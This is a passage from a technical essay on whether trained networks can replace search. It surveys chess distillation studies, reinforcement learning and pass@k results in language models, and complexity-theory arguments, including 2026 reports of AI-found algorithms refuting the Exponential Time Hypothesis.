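Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of whether training can absorb search in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They used distillation, which trains a fast model to reproduce the answers of a slower or larger system. The slow system was Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program, which searches a tree of moves and scores the resulting positions with a small, fast network. Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion values of $Q(s,a)$, here the estimated percentage chance of winning after move $a$ in position $s$. Computing them one at a time on a single machine would have taken about 24 years.

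They then trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict these values. The largest had 270 million parameters. Given a position and a move, it outputs probabilities for 128 equal ranges of winning chance, and the player picks the move with the highest expected value:

$$\hat a(s) = \arg\max_a\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim P_\theta(\cdot|s,a)}[Z].$$

This takes one pass for each legal move, about 30 in a typical position, rather than the single pass described in the view. But the player never examines the opponent's reply, and it does no extra computation when a move's consequences lie further ahead. Ruoss and colleagues also tried a single-pass version that predicts Stockfish's preferred move. Among small networks, it solved 65.7% of a set of puzzles, compared with 83.3% for the version that predicts move values. They attributed most of that difference to the amount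 of data, since each position provides only one preferred move but about 30 move values to learn from.

They compared the large network with Stockfish, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method:

| Player | Rating in engine tournament | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network alone | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network alone | 1,992 | 82.0% |
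| Leela, policy network alone | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| 270-million-parameter transformer | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, value network alone | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move (the teacher) | 2,711 | 99.8% |
| Leela, 400 simulations per move | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds per position | 2,935 | 100.0% |

The transformer beat both of AlphaZero's networks by a wide margin and nearly equalled AlphaZero with search on the puzzles. But it was rated 412 Elo points below its teacher, which implies an expected score of about 9% against it.

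In fast games against people on Lichess, the same network had a rating of 2,895, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. The 600-point difference from its tournament rating comes partly from the separate pools of players, whose ratings may not be comparable. Ruoss and colleagues also suspect that other programs exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more reliably. People also tend to resign lost games, while programs play on, which exposes a weakness in how the network finishes won games. A forced mate in three and a forced mate in five both count as a 100% chance of winning, so the network could switch between winning plans without completing any of them. To fix this, Ruoss and colleagues added a little search. Whenever the network's top five moves all scored above 99%, they checked the position with Stockfish, and if Stockfish also evaluated the game as won, they played its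 choice among the five.

### Memory, generalisation and the remaining gap

Memorising the 15 billion training answers can explain little of the network's 95.4% score on puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions also appeared in the training data, so recall of starting positions could account for little more than one point of that score. The overlap was higher for the ordinary positions in the test set, at 14.7%, but most of it came from the first few moves of a game. As in Go, nearly every position after the opening is new, so the network must have learned something that carries over to unfamiliar positions.

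Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested how far this ability carries over beyond the training data, using a network of the same size. They trained it to predict Stockfish's preferred move, after removing all positions with an unusual set of pieces, such as three white queens. It fully solved 54.7% of puzzles of the kind they had removed, slightly below its 58.8% on ordinary puzzles. They then entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. In standard chess it came third of six, 115 points above the version set to level 2. In Chess960, which keeps the rules but shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns, it came fifth, 124 points below the same opponent. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, it came last.

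Stockfish works out its moves afresh, so it treats a shuffled starting position like any other. The network had absorbed what search finds in the positions that people usually reach, but much less of the ability to find good moves anywhere. Its ratings against the players it met on Lichess were nonetheless almost equal in standard chess and Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on familiar patterns and openings, so the shuffle hurts both sides. Horde is a harsher test than Chess960 because it changes the goal of the game, and nothing in the network's training reflected that change.

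Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether a larger network would close the gap to Stockfish. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and roughly doubling the size again added 40. If every further doubling also added 40, the network would need to be about a thousand times larger to match Stockfish, though two steps are a poor basis for extrapolation. With the number of parameters held fixed, puzzle accuracy peaked at 16 layers and was slightly lower at 32. Part of the gap would remain at any size because the network's only input is the current position, so it can't detect when a repetition is about to make the game a draw.

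### The Chessformer networks

A better design helped more than a larger network. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input and learns how squares relate to each other. Opposite corners can be more closely related than neighbouring squares, because a bishop can cross the board in one move. The paper's largest network was rated 2,347 when it chose its move in a single pass. The network of Ruoss and colleagues was rated 2,299 on the same scale and needed about 30 times as much computation.

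Monroe and Chalmers also give an example in which their network evaluated a position better than a search did. In a tournament game Leela, using a related network, had built a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side can't break down. Their network put the chance of a draw at 76% and strongly favoured the only move that held the position. Stockfish had examined 11 billion positions and still evaluated it as an easy win for the other side. They chose the position to illustrate a known weakness of programs like Stockfish, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. It does show that a network's immediate evaluation can be more accurate than a long search when the stronger side has no way to break through.

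*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) improved the design further. Its 191-million-parameter network has a rating of 2,374 from one pass. When it looks one move ahead, using one pass per legal move, it reaches 2,466, four points below the rating Ruoss and colleagues measured for AlphaZero searching with 400 simulations. The two figures come from different tournaments with a shared reference point, so the match is approximate, but it is good evidence for the modest version of the view.

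The way Monroe and colleagues trained their network also fits the idea that search is a source of data. They used a fixed set of games that an earlier version of Leela had played against itself, examining 600 positions per move. In early experiments, networks trained on games from quite different versions of Leela became almost equally strong. Monroe and colleagues infer that the strength of the player that produced the games matters much more than the network inside it.

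Even so, Leela's developers kept search. The full program gained more than 100 Elo points at each of three time limits when the new network replaced an older one of similar size. It then used search to win several tournaments against fields that included Stockfish.

### Playing without search is a different task

Networks like these learn to imitate a player that searches, but then have to play without searching. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) argue that imitation is the wrong target, for two reasons. First, the search's move ratings are only a rough guide to which move gives a player without search the best chance of winning. For instance, a sacrifice that wins only with exact play afterwards suits a player who will search again on every later move, but it may lose for one who won't. Second, the training positions come from games between stronger players,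 so the network has seldom seen the positions it reaches through mistakes those players don't make.

Miłosz and colleagues therefore took a released Chessformer network and let it play itself with no search at any stage. Let $v(s)$ be the network's estimate of the expected score for the side to move, from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. A move $a$ that leads from $s$ to $s'$ has the advantage

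$$A(s,a) = \big(1 - v(s')\big) - v(s).$$

If the network expects to score 0.50 before the move and then gives the opponent 0.40, the mover's expected score has risen to 0.60 and the advantage is 0.10. Training makes moves with a positive advantage more likely. It minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\log \pi(a|s)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{base}}\,\|\,\pi)\big]$$

plus a term that trains the value estimate. Here $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ the original network. The penalty, with weight $\beta$, becomes very large if the policy stops considering a move that the original network thought promising. Without any such penalty the policy collapsed, and nearly all its probability went to a single opening line.

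After 2,000 training steps, the network solved 94.9% of 100,000 puzzles, up from 93.9%, and found 81% of forced mates in four, up from 77%. Its playing strength hardly changed, rising 12 Elo points with one version of the method and 17 with the other. The margin of error was about 8 points, and Miłosz and colleagues warn that the larger gain is inflated because they picked the best of many runs. When they trained the same network directly on puzzle solutions, it solved 96.8% of the puzzles but lost 258 Elo points. Puzzle scores alone are therefore weak evidence that a network has absorbed what search contributes to a whole game.

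The most telling result concerns which mistakes the training corrected. The original network chose a wrong move in 6,840 puzzle positions. Miłosz and colleagues sorted these by how much probability it had given to the right move:

| Original probability of the right move | Positions | Corrected by training |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 390 | 0% |
| 5–15% | 1,345 | about 4% |
| 15–30% | 2,897 | 21–22% |
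| Above 30% | 2,208 | about 41% |

The right move had been the network's second choice in 71% of the failures, and training corrected 29% of those. Training corrected none of the 186 failures in which the right move had ranked sixth or lower.

This is because the method can reward only moves that the policy tries, so a move the network almost never plays is almost never rewarded, even if it is good. A search can examine such a move anyway, and Stockfish examined every legal move to make the training data for Ruoss and colleagues. So a network may be able to absorb search only if a search keeps supplying corrections that the network would not find by itself. However, the limit may be less firm than the zeros suggest, because the training was short and included a penalty to keep the policy close to where it started.

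### What reinforcement learning stores in a language model

A similar question arises for reasoning models. Reinforcement learning of the kind that produced R1 samples several attempts at each problem and rewards the correct ones, which amounts to a simple kind of search. If training absorbs that search, the trained model should solve on its first attempt problems that the base model it started from solves only after many.

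The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a base model solves problem A with probability 0.30 per attempt and problem B with probability 0.02. Training raises A to 0.90 and lowers B to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but the trained model can no longer solve B, however many attempts it gets. With 256 attempts, the base model would almost certainly solve both problems.

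Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern repeatedly. They compared base and trained versions of open models with up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as attempts increased, often within tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In one run the researchers followed from start to finish, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

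Lucky guesses don't explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one valid derivation for 24 of the 25 problems. On a competition mathematics set, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though the researchers checked this on only two problems.

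These figures suggest that training absorbed some of the search, but not most of it. If the trained model had fully absorbed a search of 256 attempts, its pass@1 would equal the base model's pass@256. Across six training algorithms, it was more than 40 percentage points lower. The comparison is unfair to the trained model in one respect, because pass@k counts a success even when nobody could tell which of the 256 answers was right. The base model's wide coverage is useful when a program can check the answers, but otherwise a model that is right more often on its first attempt is far more useful.

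Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, tested fewer attempts and many more ways of sampling. They compared the base and trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on the benchmark Math500, using 24 decoding methods, which are rules for choosing each next token or for branching and resampling. With 1, 2 or 4 samples, the trained model did better with every method. The base model matched or beat it with 2 of the methods at 8 samples and with 13 at 16 samples.

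They also fitted a rule for how many base-model samples $N_{\text{base}}$ it takes to match $N_{\text{RL}}$ samples from the trained model:

$$N_{\text{base}} \approx \alpha\, N_{\text{RL}}^{\,\beta}.$$

On Math500, $\beta$ was 0.6, so when the trained model gets four times as many samples, the base model needs only about 2.3 times as many as before to match it. The advantage of training therefore shrinks as sampling grows. On two benchmarks outside mathematics, $\beta$ was about 1, so the base model had to increase its samples by about the same factor as the trained model. The rule predicted the trained model's scores to within 3.4 percentage points on average, but a much simpler baseline that used the base model's greedy decoding did about as well, so the exact form of the rule deserves little weight. Sun and colleagues call this a qualified form of "internalized search". They claim only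 that the trained model behaves as if it had a search built in, not that it runs one.

Sun and colleagues cite contrary evidence from ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, which reports that prolonged reinforcement learning solved tasks that the base model failed even with large numbers of samples. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also disagrees with Yue and colleagues, for training that presents problems in a planned order. Neither result contradicts Yue and colleagues' measurements, which covered particular training runs and left open whether longer training would overtake the base model. A long run might go much further than a short one, because a model that improves a little can sample solutions that were previously out of its reach, and training can then reinforce them. Distillation is another way to surpass the base model. A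 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's written solutions beat its own base model at every number of attempts that Yue and colleagues tried.

These trained models all still write out their reasoning before they answer. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of attempts they need, but each attempt can itself be a long search. So these results show that training can absorb repeated sampling, which is a much smaller step than absorbing search into a single pass.

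Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, tested something closer to that by teaching chess to a 7-billion-parameter language model. They first trained it on different kinds of examples and then applied reinforcement learning. Examples that gave only the best move, with no reasoning, were among the most effective. Written-out versions of a tree search made the model worse, possibly because they repeated the same phrasing and contained few informative words. But after training on single best moves, the model's written reasoning often did not match the move it then played. The model had apparently absorbed much of the answer already, and its written search was no longer a reliable account of how it chose. Training on sequences of several good moves produced about the same playing strength, and the reasoning matched the moves.

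### What would vindicate the view

The modest version of the view already has good support in board games, where later networks without search have matched earlier programs that used it. The ambitious version requires evidence that search stops helping. In chess, a network without search would have to match its teacher, stay as strong when the starting position is shuffled, and gain almost nothing from having search added back.

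The last condition is the hardest to meet. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, Leela's value network was 426 rating points stronger than AlphaZero's, yet 400 simulations still added 440 points to Leela's rating, compared with 478 for AlphaZero. The two programs have different designs, but if search were becoming redundant, its contribution should have fallen much further.

For language models, the equivalent result would be a model whose immediate answer, with no written reasoning, is right as often as its best answer after long reasoning and hundreds of attempts. This would have to be true on new kinds of problems as well as those it trained on. Even then, if training needed search to find the answers, an agent that kept learning would still have to search, but it would do so before the problem arrived.

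## The case that some problems always need search

If some problems require computation at the moment of decision, however good the training was, then training can never fully replace search. Support for this view comes mainly from complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how much computation a problem requires. The chess experiments measured only particular networks, and a better network might always perform better, whereas a theorem can cover every network of a given size, including those nobody has trained.

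For this purpose, a trained network is a circuit, meaning a fixed arrangement of simple operations that turns an input into an output. Training picks the circuit by setting the network's weights (its adjustable numbers), and there is no limit on how long training can take. So a proof that a learned policy can't solve a problem has to rule out every possible setting of the weights. Mathematicians have done this for some problems without relying on unproved assumptions, but for others they have needed such assumptions. One of the assumptions they used most turned out to be false in October 2026.

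### Counting networks

There are $2^n$ possible inputs of $n$ bits, so there are $2^{2^n}$ functions that assign a yes-or-no answer to each input. A network with $W$ weights of $b$ bits each has $2^{bW}$ possible settings and can compute at most that many of these functions. With 50-bit inputs and a trillion 16-bit weights, the network has one bit of storage for about every 70 inputs, so it can compute only a tiny fraction of the functions. Claude Shannon used a similar count in 1949 to show that almost every function of $n$ bits needs a circuit of roughly $2^n/n$ gates, where a gate is a single operation such as AND or OR.

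Making the network larger always lets it compute new functions, up to that maximum. We can prove this by starting from the function that always answers no and changing its answer on one input at a time until it becomes one of Shannon's hard functions. Each change raises the number of gates required by at most about $n$, enough to recognise that one input and flip the answer. The number therefore can't skip any range wider than this on its way to the maximum. Theorists call this result the circuit-size hierarchy.

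These limits on learned policies are proved, but they also apply to search. There are only $2^L$ programs of $L$ bits, so search programs of that length can compute at most $2^L$ functions between them, however long they run. Most functions have no pattern, so storing one takes nearly as much memory as a full table of its answers. If anything, the counting argument is a reason to add memory.

A variation on it does favour slow computation. Suppose a network is so small that it has only $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible settings. A program a few lines long can go through the inputs in order, run every network that has matched its answers so far, and give the opposite of the majority's answer. Each answer rules out at least half of the remaining networks, so none is left after 21 inputs, and no network of that size can match the program, however it is trained. But for a trillion 16-bit weights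 the program would have to run $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ networks, which no agent with limited computation could do, and the problem it solves is of no interest except that the networks can't solve it.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem is a better-known argument against learned skill. David Wolpert proved a version for learning in 1996 and, with William Macready, a version for search in 1997. All learners do equally well on inputs outside their training data when their results are averaged over every possible function, with each function counted equally. On yes-or-no questions, they do no better than random guessing. Suppose an agent has seen the answers to six of the eight possible three-bit inputs. Four functions fit what it has seen, one for each way of answering the other two inputs. Whatever it predicts for those two, it will get both right under one function, one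 right under two functions, and neither right under the fourth, for an average of one out of two.

In such a world, only testing answers on the case itself would help. If one option in 1,000 is good and its position is random, a policy that names a single option succeeds 0.1% of the time, while an agent that can test 500 succeeds half the time. Under the 1997 theorem, every order of testing is equally good, so a more sophisticated search method would not help.

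The theorem's weak point is that it averages uniformly over functions that, by Shannon's count, are nearly all noise, unlike real problems. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues did well on unfamiliar positions, which would be extremely unlikely if chess positions had random scores. The theorem still shows that a policy generalises only if its built-in assumptions suit the problems it faces. A tree search that drops unpromising branches depends on similar assumptions.

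### What storage can save

A combination lock gives the simplest proof that a problem can need search in the strict sense. If someone sets a lock with 10,000 combinations at random after the agent's training ends, the agent needs about 5,000 tries on average, and no training can lower that number. But the lock is hard because the agent lacks information, so unlimited computation would not help either. An agent that could hear the tumblers or see the owner's diary might need only one try.

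Suppose the agent knows the problem in advance and can prepare. The task is to invert a function $f$ on $N$ possible inputs, so the agent receives $y$ and must find an $x$ with $f(x)=y$. Finding a cipher's secret key is one example. With $N = 10^{12}$, pure search takes up to a trillion evaluations of $f$ per case, and pure storage needs a table with a trillion entries.

In 1980 the cryptographer Martin Hellman found a mixture that needs far less of both. In preparation, the agent picks a random input, applies $f$, turns the output into a new input by some fixed rule, and repeats this 10,000 times. It stores only the first and last points of the chain. Given $y$, it continues the chain from there until it reaches a stored last point, goes back to the matching first point, and reruns that chain to find the input that produced $y$. Chains that collide merge and waste effort, so Hellman used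 many separate tables with a different rule for each. With 10,000 tables of 10,000 chains, the memory $M$ is $10^8$ entries and the time $T$ is $10^8$ steps, which satisfies his general tradeoff:

$$T\cdot M^2 = N^2, \qquad 10^{8}\cdot(10^{8})^2 = 10^{24} = (10^{12})^2.$$

Time and memory are each a ten-thousandth of what the pure methods need. Ten times as much memory would cut the time by a factor of 100, to a million steps. The preparation takes about $10^{12}$ evaluations, roughly as many as two ordinary searches, so it reduces total computation within a few cases, even though tables of this size hold the answer only a little more than half the time. This is amortization with known computing requirements, and under these requirements the best design uses both storage and fresh computation.

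In 1990, Andrew Yao proved a limit on how much preparation can reduce the fresh work. He considered an agent that can evaluate $f$ but can't inspect how it works (the black-box setting), and functions that give every input a different output. For these functions, $T\cdot M$ must be at least $N$, apart from small factors. An agent with room for $10^8$ entries therefore needs at least about 10,000 steps per case, however long it trained. Hellman's method reaches that limit for such functions because their chains never merge. For functions in general, it takes $10^8$ steps, and Yao's bound doesn't rule out a faster method.

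Yao's theorem comes closest to proving that a stored skill can't replace work on the case at hand, but it depends on treating the function as a closed box. Real functions come with a description, which may reveal a shortcut. For example, if $f$ adds 7 to its input, inverting it takes one subtraction. Proving that a particular function with a known description is hard to invert would settle much larger questions, including whether P equals NP.

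### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Language models have a more specific limit because a transformer's forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes the whole input in parallel, so a pass contains few sequential steps. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that this limits a pass to a class of problems called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve when their gates can take majority votes. The proof assumes that the precision of the network's numbers grows only slowly with the length of the input, which is realistic.

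Suppose someone swaps pairs among five cups thousands of times, then asks where each cup is. Most theorists think that TC⁰ doesn't contain this problem when the sequence of swaps can be any length, but this is unproven. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers, however it is trained, can track the cups through an arbitrarily long sequence in one pass. A model can avoid this limit by writing down the order of the cups after every swap. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2024 that a slightly idealised transformer can solve all problems of this sort if the number of steps it writes grows in proportion to the length of the input. If the number of steps can grow as any polynomial (such as $n^2$ or $n^3$), it can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time.

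Another limit on a single pass can be proved without any assumption. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that a program with substantially more time can solve problems that no program with less time can. A pass over an input of length $n$ takes roughly $n^2$ operations, since the network compares every token with every other. Some problem that takes $n^3$ operations is therefore out of reach for every trained transformer answering in one pass. The proof constructs an artificial problem, much like the majority-defying program, so ordinary examples such as the cups still depend on the assumption about TC⁰.

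But following the cups is not a search, because the model records one arrangement after another and never considers an alternative. Nor does the task need thousands of steps in a row. Merging neighbouring swaps in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on, handles 1,024 swaps in ten rounds. The task needs more depth, which a deeper network or one that loops would provide just as well as written reasoning does.

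### More computation is not the same as search

Most theorems about hard problems establish that a problem needs a certain amount of computation, but not what that computation must consist of. For example, in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Bill Gasarch describes OpenAI's November 2026 proof that multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes at least $n^{2.25}/2$ multiplications or divisions. For $n = 10{,}000$, that is 500 million operations to produce a matrix with 100 million entries. The bound holds for arithmetic circuits, and nobody has a matching one for circuits that work on single bits. Matrix multiplication is most of what a neural network does in a forward pass, and it involves no search.

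The same OpenAI paper contained a result that its publishers had not pointed out. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams read the proof and found a lower bound of $n$ times a power of $\log n$ for element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all the items in a list differ. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) supplies a computer-checked translation from the kind of network in OpenAI's proof to ordinary circuits. Every earlier bound of this type for bit-level circuits was only proportional to $n$, so until late 2026 no one had ruled out, for any natural problem of this kind, a circuit only a constant number of times larger than its input. Element distinctness doesn't need search either, since an agent can sort the list and compare neighbours.

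Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved a more famous bound a day earlier. The permanent of an $n\times n$ grid of numbers is a sum over all the ways of picking one entry from each row and column, with the picked entries multiplied together. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that circuits built from addition and multiplication need a size of at least

$$2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$$

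to compute it, where $\Omega$ hides a constant factor. This is more than any polynomial, though only just. If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, the bound equals $n^2$ at $n = 256$ and reaches $n^3$ only at about 134 million. Like the matrix bound it concerns arithmetic, and Fortnow stresses that such circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones. He gives the example of testing whether a circuit ever produces anything but zero. For arithmetic circuits of the relevant kind a fast randomised method exists, and for bit-level circuits the corresponding question is as hard as any in NP.

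### P versus NP

NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, meaning in polynomial time. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs. But even among 1,000 users there are more than $10^{263}$ groups of 300, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all. Tens of thousands of other problems in scheduling, routing and logic are equivalent to this one, so a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all.

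These problems look like the natural home of search, and most theorists believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that no fast method exists. The question is open. Fortnow describes what a proof would have to do in terms that fit learned policies exactly: it must show that every possible set of weights fails, along with every other efficient algorithm. (Strictly, the view needs slightly more than P ≠ NP, because training without limit might store information in the weights that no efficient program could work out.)

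One difficulty with using P ≠ NP as an argument for search is that if no fast method exists, search isn't fast on the hardest cases either. Suppose a problem with $n$ variables takes $2^n$ steps by any method, and one forward pass of a learned policy can handle up to $n = 40$. A search with a million times as much computation can handle up to about $n = 60$. An agent needs search for such a problem only if it meets cases in the narrow range between those sizes, because the policy can solve smaller cases and neither can solve larger ones.

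The other difficulty is that theorems about P and NP concern worst cases. Fortnow points out that P ≠ NP could be true while solvers and neural networks work well on all the problems people care about. P = NP could also be true while the algorithm for solving NP problems is too slow to use.

A proof that such problems need exhaustive search has to exclude methods that nobody has imagined yet, so it isn't enough that no better method seems possible. A journal article claimed that SAT, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true, needs exhaustive search, and presented this as a proof that P ≠ NP. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, replied that the article falls far short of a proof because it makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible SAT algorithms. A year later, AI systems found a previously unimagined method of the kind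 that a proof of unavoidable search has to exclude.

### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT, a version of SAT, is the problem of deciding whether any setting of $n$ true-or-false variables makes every clause in a list true. Each clause has three parts, such as "A or B or not C", and is true if at least one of them is. Trying every setting takes $2^n$ steps. By 2026 the best general algorithms had cut this to about $1.307^n$, so each added variable multiplied the work by about 1.307.

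Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that this kind of growth is unavoidable. Under their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c > 0$. Under a stronger form, SETH, the running time of the best possible algorithm gets closer to that of trying all $2^n$ settings as clauses get longer. If either hypothesis is true, no algorithm can avoid exponential work on a very common problem.

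OpenAI announced a refutation of both in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new running time, apart from a polynomial factor, as

$$2^{O\left(n\,\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

The algorithm also counts the solutions. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another algorithm, found independently. Both are subexponential, meaning the exponent grows more slowly than $n$, so the factor by which each added variable multiplies the work falls towards 1 as formulas get longer, though extremely slowly. The table gives the exponent per variable, assuming that the constant hidden in the running-time formula is 1 and logarithms are to base 2.

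| Variables | Exponent per variable |
|---|---|
| 65,536 | 1.00 |
| about $10^{19}$ | 0.75 |
| about $10^{77}$ | 0.50 |
| about $10^{308}$ | 0.31 |

The older algorithms have an exponent of 0.386 per variable at every size. On these assumptions, the new formula overtakes them at about $10^{168}$ variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The real threshold is even higher. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the paper's settings that its best algorithm uses exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The method that refuted the need for exponential search therefore still searches exhaustively on every formula a computer could hold.

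Standard practical solvers try values until they reach a contradiction, work out which earlier choices caused it, and add a clause that forbids that combination. They can often handle very large formulas this way, though they still fail on some. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever outperform these solvers.

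The refutation matters more for what people can infer. Many results had the form "if ETH is true, this problem needs that much time". One was that checking every group of size $k$ is essentially the best possible way to find $k$ mutual friends among $n$ people. The conclusions of these results may still be true, but they have lost their support. Any argument that learned policies can't replace search has also lost its support if it relied on ETH or SETH.

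The algorithm does not help with much of NP. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a list of cities. Translating a tour problem into 3-SAT produces many more variables than there are cities. If 100 cities became 10,000 variables, even a large saving in the exponent would leave more work than the $2^{100}$ steps of the direct method. The algorithm also gives nothing new for Subset Sum, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a separate, small improvement for Subset Sum, from about $2^{0.5n}$ steps to $2^{0.49n}$, which halves the work at $n = 100$.

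Fortnow had defended the use of such assumptions ten years before. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), he granted that nobody could be completely confident of SETH but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it soon, and for a decade they didn't. Two other standard assumptions, about finding three numbers in a list that sum to zero and about shortest paths in a network, were disproved in the same month as ETH. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces notes Gasarch had written two years earlier on why people believed those two. He gave as reasons that many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms, and that he shared the opinion. P ≠ NP has stronger support, since a fast algorithm for SAT would solve every other problem in NP. Even so, decades of failure by human researchers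 now look like weaker evidence that a problem needs search than they did in 2025.

### Problems that nobody has solved before

The argument from novelty concerns problems that training did not cover, whereas complexity theory concerns the hardest cases of a fixed problem. Beren Millidge points out that a learned policy in a new situation is only as good as its generalisation. This implies that an agent that keeps meeting new situations must keep working some of them out. A chess program with a tree search needs only the rules and enough computation to reach any strength, whereas a learned player needs millions of games. Millidge also imagines asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves a problem open today. The training data contain only present-day writers' guesses about such a book, so a model that fits the data better will produce better guesses, not the solution.

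One reply is that a network may learn methods as well as answers, and a method can carry over to problems unlike any in the training data. Reasoning models, for example, have learned ways to check their work and backtrack. But a model that applies these methods to a new problem is still searching, so learning them blurs the distinction between intuition and search more than it removes the need for search.

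A more serious objection is that novelty favours search only where the agent has rules or tests that stay correct in the new case. A tree search that scored positions with a network trained on ordinary chess would misjudge positions in a variant with a different goal, such as Horde. More search would then find moves that score well only because the network is wrong.

Mathematics meets that condition, because a computer can check a proof of a theorem that nobody has proved before. Open problems are also new in the relevant sense, since no training data contains their solutions. Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its 3-SAT algorithm with 14 million output tokens and no human input. That is nearly 800 times the roughly 18,000 tokens DeepSeek-R1 used on the hardest competition problems.

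Not all of those tokens went to search, since even a model that knew the answer would need some to write it down. If the finished argument was 50,000 tokens long, an invented but plausible length, the other 99.6% presumably went to attempts, checks and revisions. Anthropic's statement doesn't include the size of the model or the number of other runs that failed, and both would affect the total compute the discovery took.

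Users of the public models have also disclosed their settings. Khanna, Putterman and Song found a deterministic linear-time method for the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a network. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their acknowledgement that the main ideas came entirely from GPT-6.2 Astra, running on a mixture of its "Ultra" and "Max" effort settings. Working longer does not guarantee a solution, however. OpenAI's October release solved 372 major open problems, but according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), the model had solved fewer than 10% of those it received.

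This is good evidence that the strongest current systems need a lot of test-time compute to prove new theorems, but not that any particular theorem will always need it. Within days of the ETH refutation, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof, and later models can learn those proofs from their training data without repeating the search. This suggests that search is needed for problems that are new at the time, and that the need will last only as long as there are new problems that someone wants solved.

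### What would settle the point

The decisive theoretical result would be a proof that some problem in NP cannot be solved by circuits of polynomial size. That would rule out a learned policy for the problem's hardest cases, however the policy was trained. To matter to an agent, the proof would also have to cover the kinds of cases the agent meets, and a further argument would have to show that the extra work must consist of comparing alternatives. Nobody has such an argument outside the black-box setting. A fast, practical algorithm for SAT would be strong evidence against the claim that some problems always need search. An agent could then use a fixed procedure to solve any planning and scheduling problems it could write as formulas, although the procedure might still take longer than a forward pass.

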